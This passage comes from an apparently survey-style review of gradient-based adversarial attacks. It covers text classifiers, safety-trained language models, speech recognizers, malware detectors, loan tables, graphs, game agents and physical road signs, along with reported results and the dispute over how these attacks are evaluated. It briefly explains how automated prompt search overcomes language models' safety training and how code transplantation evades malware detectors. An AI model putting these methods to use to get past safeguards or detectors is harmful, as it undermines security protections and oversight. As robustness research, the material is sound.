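A common remedy is to use the scores only to make a shortlist, then compute the true loss for each token on it. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), which studies harmful training examples, and *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) both shortlist the 50 best-scored tokens at a position. In the toy example, testing the top two would be enough to find "decent". *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models malfunction, instead limits the search to nearby tokens, where the linear estimate is more accurate.

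To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts and recomputes the gradient after each change. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and kept 10 candidate texts at each step. On more than 90% of the articles, the attack made the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's label for an article about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

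People could usually still read the altered articles, with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% on the originals. The network was more sensitive because its internal representation of a misspelled word could resemble that of a different word. Its representation of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was closest to that of "moral".

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used HotFlip for adversarial training, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Perturbing the character embeddings using Miyato and colleagues' method cut it only to 87.4%, so training on real character changes protected better against them.

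To attack a word-based sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a similar embedding. They also excluded common function words and different forms of the same word. With one or two substitutions allowed, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the correctly classified test sentences.

The scoring formula is still used for other purposes. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning to make the text less useful for training an unauthorized copy.

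### Optimizing over mixtures of words

A continuous relaxation lets the attacker use ordinary gradient descent by replacing each word with a weighted mixture of words. In the toy example, a mixture of 70% "good" and 30% "fine" has the embedding (1, 2.3). The attacker can adjust the percentages gradually, then convert the mixtures back to real words.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gave every token in the vocabulary an adjustable number θ at each position in the text. The weight of token *j* at a position is

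πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, each *g* is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and *T* is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token, so the mixture resembles a real word. The noise makes different tokens win in different draws, so the attack optimizes a whole distribution of texts instead of a single one.

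The attack starts with most of the weight on the original text. It minimizes a logit margin like Carlini and Wagner's together with two penalties, one for low fluency as measured by a language model and one for low similarity to the original as measured by an automatic score. After 100 steps, it draws discrete texts from the distribution until one causes an error.

Guo and colleagues compared their attack with query-based attacks, which submit altered texts to the classifier and use its outputs to choose the next change. The target was BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned as a classifier. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with the average number of queries in brackets where they reported it.

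| Attack | News topics | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| Relaxation, white-box | 2.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Relaxation, made on GPT-2 and transferred | 8.8% (107) | 2.6% (43) | 8.5% (116) |
| BERT-Attack (query-based) | 10.6% (213) | 5.1% (273) | 11.4% (454) |
| TextFooler (query-based) | 12.6% (357) | 6.6% (743) | 13.6% (1,134) |

The gradient attack did better than the query-based ones, but part of its lead may come from differences in the changes each attack allows. On Yelp, the transferred attack beat the white-box one, which suggests that the white-box figure is not the worst case. The transferred attack could try up to 1,000 texts instead of 100, and its texts were less similar to the originals. The query counts leave out the work done on GPT-2. The white-box attack took about 20 seconds per text in total, roughly as long as BERT-Attack.

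The method can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. *TextGrad* (2022), another gradient-based attack, also leaves insertions and deletions to future work. Adversarial training with TextGrad's examples made text classifiers more robust.

### Gradients against queries

Query-based attacks measure the effect of each change directly, which avoids the inaccurate linear estimate. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used such an attack to reduce a character-based network to chance accuracy by changing five characters per text.

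No method can test every combination of changes in a long text. With 10 possible substitutes for each of 20 words, there are 11²⁰ − 1 altered texts, or about 7 × 10²⁰. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of searching this space while keeping the permitted substitutions the same. The table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The last three methods go through the words once in a fixed order, choosing the best substitute for each.

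| Search method | Substitutes from word embeddings | From WordNet | From HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm (evolves 60 texts at once) | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Greedy, all words tried at each step | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Words ordered by effect of deleting them | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
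| Words ordered by size of gradient | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |

Ordering words by gradient saved queries but was sometimes little better than a random order. On pairs of short sentences, with HowNet substitutes, it did much worse, at 68.4% against 82.6%. A large gradient means the network is sensitive to tiny changes in a word's embedding, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the available substitutes. This experiment used the gradient only to decide which words to replace first, so it did not test how HotFlip scores substitutes.

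The choice of permitted substitutes mattered more than the search method. Changing the source of substitutes changed beam search's result from 42.7% to 95.6%, a larger difference than between any two search methods in the same column. WordNet and HowNet are databases of related words. The word-embedding column had an extra similarity requirement.

Xu and colleagues compared HotFlip's substitution scores directly with TextFooler. HotFlip took 0.3 seconds per short Yelp review and 0.6 seconds per longer one, while TextFooler took 1 and 8 seconds. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, changing one word lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1% with HotFlip and to 49.9% with TextFooler. But TextFooler had stricter rules for preserving meaning, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to gradients alone.

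### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

TextFooler has received the most scrutiny from human readers. It ranks words by how much the classifier's scores change when they are deleted, then replaces them with synonyms in that order. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced the method and reported that people gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time for movie reviews and 85% for pairs of sentences. The sample had only 100 altered texts of each kind, and matching labels don't show that the meaning was preserved, since a review can stay negative even if its details change completely.

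In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people directly whether the attacks' changes preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and another synonym-based attack 2.70, both below 4 (agree). In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In 50% of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

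Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgment and rejected substitutions that added grammatical errors. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, but success rates on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. On movie reviews under the strict rules, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 10.6% of texts with about 27 queries each, and a more thorough search with a genetic algorithm succeeded on only 12.0% with more than 4,400. Most of the original success therefore came from a loose definition of an acceptable change. The strict thresholds probably also reject some valid substitutions, so these classifiers may be less robust than the low success rates imply.

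Other studies support the criticism. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people rated only 22–24% of TextFooler's substitutions above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labeled only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly. One substitution changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

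In the largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 participants original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-based attacks.

| Texts | Correct sentiment label | Suspected of computer alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Altered, all nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Altered by TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Altered by BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

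BAE uses a language model to propose words that fit the context, but "terrible" can fit a sentence as well as "wonderful". People labeled its altered texts with close to the 50% accuracy they would get by guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28% of the altered texts had changed class for human readers. This probably overestimates the effect of the alterations, because people also mislabeled 11% of the originals. The study may also have given heavily altered texts more weight than they have in practice.

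None of the nine attacks used gradients, but gradient attacks have the same problem. Guo and colleagues' method changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a sentence about pesticide limits, and they counted this as a success even though it clearly alters the meaning. Their automatic similarity score had not prevented the change. Xu and colleagues found that when HotFlip altered short Yelp reviews, the results were poor paraphrases of the originals.

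### Large language models

In many attacks on large language models, the attacker wants a particular kind of output and doesn't need to preserve the meaning of an existing text. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining an acceptable change to a text, but the attacker must still search over discrete words for an input that works.

In 2023, gradient-guided text search was still weak on aligned language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo (2023) showed that existing text attacks could fail even where brute force found an adversarial input. By contrast, small changes to images easily led models that accept both images and text to produce harmful output. They conjectured that better text attacks might achieve the same control.

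Later that year, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) described a stronger method by Zou and colleagues, which combined gradients with greedy search to automatically find prompts that overcame models' safety training. The survey attributes models' greater vulnerability to attacks through images than through text to the many dimensions of images. An image also lets an attacker follow the gradient in small steps and combine thousands of tiny changes. The number of possible inputs is probably not the main reason for the difference, since even 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ texts.

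By 2026, gradients were one of several tools for optimizing text. The software framework *TROPT* (2026) includes HotFlip and its successors, continuous relaxations, and gradient-free methods. The gradient-free methods work with any loss an attacker can compute, even a non-differentiable one, and some require only that the attacker can submit tokens and evaluate the result. White-box search was also still improving, and the success of agents at inventing attacks in *Claudini* suggests that earlier methods had left considerable room for better optimization.

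## Experiments on sound, software, tables, graphs and game-playing agents

Researchers have adapted gradient attacks on images to sound, software, tables, graphs and game-playing agents, with uneven success. An attack on an image can change each pixel independently, and almost any small change leaves a valid picture. Attacks on other kinds of data are more constrained. A speech recognizer has to transcribe an altered recording as a particular sentence, an altered program has to run, and the figures in an altered loan record have to agree with one another. In a graph, one new link can affect several predictions, and a game-playing agent makes thousands of predictions that depend on earlier ones.

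### Sound: a continuous signal that becomes a sentence

A sound recording is a list of numbers that an attacker can change gradually, so gradients work much as they do on pixels. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. The software converts the input's 16,000 values per second into 50 frames per second, and for each frame the network gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol.

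To get a sentence from the frames, the recognizer merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the frames a, a, b, –, –, b become "abb". Many sequences of frames lead to the same sentence, and the probability of the sentence is the sum of theirs. The negative logarithm of this sum is the CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification), which developers use to train such networks. Carlini and Wagner used it to push the recognizer toward a sentence of their choice, while lowering a cap on the loudness of the perturbation each time they succeeded. They measured loudness in decibels relative to the recording:

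20 · log₁₀(largest change / largest value in the recording)

The experiment used 100 recordings, each with ten wrong sentences as target transcriptions, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded. The added perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, a level at which the largest change is about 2.8% of the recording's peak. The attack could also make the recognizer transcribe classical music as speech with a perturbation of −20 dB, or transcribe nothing with one below −45 dB.

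FGSM could cause transcription errors but could not make the network output a chosen sentence. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the loss for the target sentence fell quickly along the FGSM direction, then leveled off well above the value needed. They attribute this to the conversion of audio into frames and to the network's many recurrent steps, which make the loss far from linear. An attacker gains nothing from a misspelled word, so FGSM's untargeted success matters little here.

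Using a loss that ignored letters once they matched the target reduced the average loudness of the perturbation to −38 dB. But these quieter examples worked reliably only when the recognizer took the most likely symbol in each frame. When it compared several candidate sentences (beam search), the output was often close to the target but not identical.

The 2018 examples stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone. They could make examples that withstood artificial noise by averaging gradients over random draws of the noise, and examples that withstood MP3 compression by ignoring the compression on the backward pass. The perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder for noise and 15 dB louder for MP3, or roughly three and six times as large. They expected later attacks to work over the air, as some image attacks already did in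 the physical world.

A decibel cap also only roughly predicts what people notice, because hearing depends on pitch and other sounds present. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters a speech model's internal features and converts them back into sound, instead of adding a small signal to the waveform. In its listening test, participants could not distinguish the original from the altered recording in 86% of the pairs.

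How well an attack transfers between speech recognizers depends heavily on how similar they are. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), an untargeted attack made on one CTC-trained recognizer raised another's word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but was ineffective against Whisper, an OpenAI model with a different design. Whisper can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged sound, was trained on 680,000 hours of labeled speech, and receives a spectrogram instead of the raw waveform. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences. In the other direction, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* found that most existing attacks made on a small Whisper model hardly affected CTC recognizers, although its own attack did transfer.

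*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that perturbations made on a public speech recognizer work almost as well on private, fine-tuned versions of it as a white-box attack would. A company that fine-tunes a public model therefore gets little protection from keeping its version private.

### Software: from features back to a working program

Many malware detectors classify a program by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a permission or calls a certain function. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained networks on such lists from DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 Android apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. Their attack works as follows:

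1. Compute the derivative of the "harmless" probability with respect to every feature.
2. Among the features that the app lacks and the attacker may add, change the one with the largest positive derivative from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat until the network calls the app harmless, no addition helps, or the attack reaches its limit on additions.

Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions in their 2013 attack on PDF detectors. Grosse and colleagues did the same, and limited the additions to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The networks still misclassified up to 85% of the malicious apps.

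This attack produces a list of features, and the attacker still has to build an app that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. An image classifier's features are the pixels, so the attacker can just save the altered picture. A feature list leaves out most of a program, so many programs share the same list, and some lists may not match any working program.

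Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for an attack on real objects. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person, and the changes must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code. They point out that the 2016 attack does not meet the last requirement, because a defender can detect permissions that an app never uses.

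Pierazzi and colleagues' attack transplants code from harmless apps into malware. It finds code with the desired feature in a harmless app, collects all the functions that this code calls, and traces backward to collect the statements that prepare its inputs. The transplanted code brings other features with it, which they call side-effect features.

Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of +1.2, where anything above zero means malware. The attacker wants to add a map screen, a feature with a weight of −1.5, which alone would lower the score to −0.3. But the map code also needs a location permission with a weight of +0.7 and a library with a weight of −0.2. With all three features, the score is +0.2, so the detector still catches the app and the attacker has to transplant something else.

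Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on the original DREBIN detector, which is linear, and on a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Using 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they showed that the attack could evade both detectors, taking a few minutes per app on average. Gradients are exact for linear detectors, so the only difficulty is building the app.

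They also prove that an attack on real programs can exist only if one exists on the feature lists. A detector that withstands every permitted change to its features is therefore safe from real attacks, provided the permitted changes include everything a real attacker can do. A small limit on the number of changed features invalidates this guarantee, because malware authors are willing to add a lot of harmless code. Researchers are still developing attacks that leave the app working, as in *DroidBreaker* (2026).

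### Tables: fields that depend on one another

Banks and insurers keep much of their data in tables, where one field often follows from others. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the example of a loan. Its monthly installment *I* depends on the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *R* and the number of months *T*:

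I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 12% a year, or 1% a month, over 36 months has an installment of $332.14. Developers usually divide each numerical field by its standard deviation before training. Suppose the standard deviations are $9,000 for the amount, 5 percentage points for the yearly rate and $270 for the installment. FGSM with ε = 0.1 then changes these fields by $900, half a point and $27. If the signs of the gradient call for a lower amount, a lower rate and a higher installment, the result is a loan that cannot exist:

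| | Amount | Yearly rate | Installment in the record | Installment by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10,000 | 12% | $332.14 | $332.14 |
| After FGSM | $9,100 | 11.5% | $359.14 | $300.08 |
| After repair | $9,100 | 11.5% | $300.08 | $300.08 |

A simple check would reject the second record before it reached the classifier. Recalculating the installment repairs the record but moves the installment $32, or 0.12 standard deviations, from its original value, which is more than ε allows.

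The loan's term causes a different problem because a table may store it in two columns, one for 36 months and one for 60, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other. FGSM can change these values to 0.9 and 0.1, which do not correspond to any real loan. Rounding them restores the original term, so the attack cannot change a category at this budget.

The share of invalid records that image-style attacks produce depends on the data and the rules. In *CaFA* (2025), when PGD had no access to the rules, 97%, 46% and 76% of its examples broke them on three datasets. Records that follow the rules may still look odd. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that FGSM examples made from Adult, a standard tabular dataset, visibly depart from the distribution of the real records.

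In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues built the rules into PGD by subtracting a penalty from the loss. The penalty is zero for a valid record and grows with each violation, such as the $59 gap between the two installments above. They compared this with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates altered records and keeps those that best balance the network's error, the size of the change and the penalty. The table shows their results for a neural network on 4,000 records from Lending Club, an American loan platform.

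| Attack | Fooled the network | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver to repair the record | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| PGD with penalties | 22.0% | 61.7% | 9.9% |
| Genetic search | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |

Repairing the records only after the attack undid the attack's effect, and penalties alone were not enough. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) added momentum, Auto-PGD's self-adjusting step sizes, a second run from a random start, and a repair after every step. On the lending data, this lowered one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, whereas the earlier version with penalties had no effect.

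The new gradient attack still did not lower the accuracy of any of five neural networks on a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules. In *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 tabular models, the same team followed the gradient attack with genetic search. On the traffic data, this lowered the accuracy of one of the five types of network from 96.0% to 0% and another from 95.1% to 40.8%, so the gradient attack had failed on these networks because of the rules, not because they were robust.

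Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the treatment of invalid records matters. They ran a form of PGD with ε = 0.1 on a small network trained on the lending data. Only about 0.1% of the altered records that changed the network's prediction were valid, an average of 3.7 per run over three runs. An evaluator who discarded the invalid records might conclude that the network was safe. When the attack recalculated the installment after every step, the count of valid records that changed the prediction rose to 2,071.

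The number of changed answers that broke no rules rose again, to 2,832.3, when Zeng and colleagues also barred changes to fields that a borrower cannot control, such as credit-bureau records. Freezing those fields left the total number of changed answers at about 2,830 and mainly kept the attack from breaking other rules. On a dataset of online payments, the same restriction cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3, probably because the network for that dataset relied mainly on fields the attacker could not control.

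### Graphs: one link changes several predictions

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and links, such as citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbors, so an attacker can change a paper's predicted class without editing its text.

Suppose a classifier averages the scores of a paper and its neighbors, and labels the paper "databases" if the average is above zero and "machine learning" otherwise. A paper with a score of 0.2 has two neighbors with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, so its average is 0.4. Linking it to one paper with a score of −1 lowers the average to 0.05, and linking it to a second such paper lowers it to −0.16, which changes the label to "machine learning". The links also change the averages of the two newly linked papers, so their labels may change too.

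A link in a graph is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount, and a citation network of 2,000 papers has almost two million possible links. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack for this setting. Nettack changes links and node features to make a neural network misclassify a chosen node, and it updates earlier calculations for each candidate change instead of starting again. The changes also worked against other models, and when the attacker knew only part of the graph.

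An attack can be conspicuous even when the number of changed links is limited, because ten new links stand out on a paper that had two. According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), Nettack therefore preserves the distribution of links per node and the patterns of features that occur together.

Developers often train a classifier on the same graph that contains the nodes it has to label. A false link can then change both the weights the network learns and the input it receives. Zügner and colleagues tested this kind of attack, called poisoning, and also attacks on networks that were already trained.

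Defenses for graphs need adaptive tests as much as defenses for images do. For example, if a defense deletes links between very different nodes, an evaluator should try an attack that adds links only between similar nodes. Results can also vary greatly between runs. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports one result for Nettack of 49.6 ± 32.4 and another of 58.3 ± 1.8. With a spread as wide as the first, a defense could lead by ten points in a single run by chance.

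### Agents: errors that matter later

A game-playing agent uses a network, called its policy, to choose an action for each frame on the screen. The frames have no correct labels, so *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) used FGSM to move the network's output away from the action it would otherwise choose. Agents trained with DQN output an estimated future score for each action instead of a probability, so the attack passed these estimates through a softmax to obtain a loss, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

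The experiment covered four Atari games and three training methods, with each agent's total score averaged over ten plays. In many cases an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is a quarter of a gray level, so the change disappears when the frame is saved with 8 bits per value. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker would need to alter the input after any such rounding.

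The share of frames on which the agent errs is a poor measure of the damage. In a 100-frame Pong rally, for example, the paddle might only have to be in the right place for the last ten frames. An attack that causes 60 wrong moves early on may not affect the score, because the agent has time to recover, while ten wrong moves at the end lose the point even though the agent chose correctly in 90% of the frames. Some errors are also harmless because two actions lead to the same result, while others leave the agent unable to recover whatever it does next.

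*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) used this unevenness to attack an agent that played Pong. The attack chose which frames to alter by using the agent's value function, which estimates future reward. This made it more efficient than an attack that altered every frame. Neither attack directly searched for the sequence of changes that would lose the most points, so the measured losses are not worst cases.

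### What carries over from images

Gradients remain a good guide to which sound samples, app features or table fields to change, but they become less useful as inputs have to satisfy more rules. An evaluator who relies on gradients alone can mistake a failed search for robustness. For example, in a defense proposed in 2021, Simonetto and colleagues gave the lending network extra yes-or-no fields, each recording whether exactly one of two other fields was at or above its average. An attacker has to keep these fields consistent with the others, but the rule has no useful derivative. The success rate of PGD with penalties fell from 9.9% to 0%, while genetic search still succeeded on 80.4% of the records.

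*TransferBreaker* notes that adaptive attacks often get past defenses that filter sound before recognition, so adaptive testing matters at least as much here as it does for images. Adversarial training also helps to some extent outside images. Zeng and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the lending network ranked bad loans above good ones. The attack that obeyed all the rules lowered this from 0.308 to 0.105, but a network with adversarial training scored 0.316 under the same attack.

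The perturbation budget carries over less well to tabular data. TabularBench allows an ℓ2 change of 0.5 on every dataset, and all five types of network it tested on malware features kept at least 93% accuracy without any defense. If the features run from 0 to 1, as in the team's 2021 study, flipping a single yes-or-no feature is an ℓ2 change of 1. An attacker then couldn't add even one imported function, so the high accuracy may have little to do with real malware.

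Scores from different kinds of data are not comparable. TabularBench measures robust accuracy only on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing web addresses, so a classifier that labeled every address as phishing would score 100%. Adversarial training raised one network's robust accuracy on web addresses from 11.0% to 91.8%, but the trained network's overall accuracy on unaltered addresses was only 70%, which means it labeled about 59% of the legitimate ones as phishing.

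Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, note that there is still no universal measure of robustness and propose a combined score for tabular data. The score gives less weight to successful attacks whose changes exceed a threshold calculated from each dataset. For example, a change one and a half times the threshold counts for 55% of its full weight. Impossible categories add to the measured size of a change only if it already exceeds the threshold, so an impossible record close to the original can still count in full.

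## Printed images and deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, the attacker usually feeds the altered data directly to the model. When the classifier gets its input from a camera, the attacker has to alter a physical object, and the printer, the lighting and the lens distort the alteration before it reaches the classifier. In July 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested how many adversarial examples still fool a classifier after such distortion.

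### Photographs of printed images

They altered ImageNet pictures using full access to Inception v3, without accounting for the camera. They printed the altered and clean versions on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photo and crop each picture from it.

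Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the photo undoes:

d = (successful examples that the network classifies correctly in the photo) / (all successful examples)

An example succeeds if the network classifies the clean file correctly and the altered file incorrectly. If an attack succeeds on 50 images and the network correctly classifies 20 of them in the photos, d is 40%.

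Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images in each experiment. They chose some sets at random and limited others to images on which the attack had worked digitally and the network was at least 80% confident. The table gives the destruction rates, with ε in gray levels.

| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | preselected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
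| BIM | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| BIM | preselected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | preselected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. On random images at ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files but only to 60.0% on photos of the printouts. Under FGSM, accuracy was about 36% on both.

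Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative attacks make subtler changes, which a photo destroys more easily. When a camera blends two neighboring pixels, an increase of 16 gray levels in both survives, but an increase in one and an equal decrease in the other cancel out. Tests with simulated distortions fit this account. Changes in brightness and contrast, which leave fine patterns in place, undid less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples at ε = 16. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

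As expected, preselection helped the attacker with FGSM. With the iterative attacks, it mostly raised the destruction rate, probably because these attacks reach high confidence through combinations of pixel values too delicate to survive being photographed.

The destruction rate makes the attacks look somewhat more robust than they are, because photographing a printed picture can itself cause errors. In the preselected FGSM set at ε = 16, the network misclassified 18% of the clean pictures after they were printed and photographed. An altered picture that is misclassified for the same reason counts as a surviving adversarial example. In the preselected least-likely-class set at ε = 2, accuracy on the photos was 93.1% for altered pictures and 92.2% for clean ones, so the attack no longer reduced accuracy.

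### The dispute over moving cameras

The 2016 experiment did not test the changing distances and angles from which a moving car sees a sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that these changes would defeat the attacks. They tested YOLO, a detector, which finds and labels objects in a scene, whereas a classifier labels a whole image. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the pictures to hide the signs from YOLO, and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from two distances to imitate a real sign a few meters from a car. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign.

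| Attack | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM, ε = 51 gray levels | 57% | 29% |
| BIM | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

BIM more than halved the detection rate up close but had almost no effect at 1.5 meters. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent. FGSM examples made on a separate sign classifier had coarser patterns and worked better at the longer distance, where they cut detection from 30% to 7%, though this test used only 30 images.

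Athalye replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% made Inception v3 stop classifying it as a desktop computer. But an attacker can optimize a single picture over many random sizes, rotations and positions at once, so that it fools the network under all of them.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) extended this method (EOT) to solid objects. They optimized the surface pattern of a 3D model across simulated viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colors. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. Inception v3 labeled the turtle a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82% of the photos and a turtle in only 2%. It labeled the baseball an espresso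 in 59% and a baseball in 10%. A wider range of conditions generally required a larger change to the object, so these attacks are somewhat less subtle than digital ones.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They optimized the stickers over photographs of real signs and simulated changes, and penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce. A small classifier of American road signs labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers also filmed the sign while driving toward it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The attack worked in 84.8% of these frames, which they had cropped to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the average success rate was about 70%.

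Lu's group objected to the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), they ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. A tight crop, resized to a fixed shape, removes most of the effect of distance and angle, while a real detector draws its boxes inaccurately and also processes the surroundings. They did not claim that detectors were immune, and two months later their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described patterns that fooled both detectors, including some on physical objects, although the changes had to be large.

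Movement therefore defeats only attacks that ignore it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports close to 80% white-box success with patches on A4-sized traffic signs, though success still falls as the camera moves away. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports 66–73% success for camouflage on a 1:18 model car, which is lower than in simulation.

### From a model to a whole car

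Commercial products contain more than a model, and attacks on them have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four vehicle models from leading brands. They used published attacks on public models to make patches intended to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, source model, sign and vehicle, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the successful attacks was one whose inventors had reported less than 20% success on unfamiliar models.

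Wang and colleagues found that these systems remember a detected sign until the car has driven past it, which is probably part of the explanation. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign on only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it an 88% chance overall. Accounting for this memory lowered the success rates of some published hiding attacks from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

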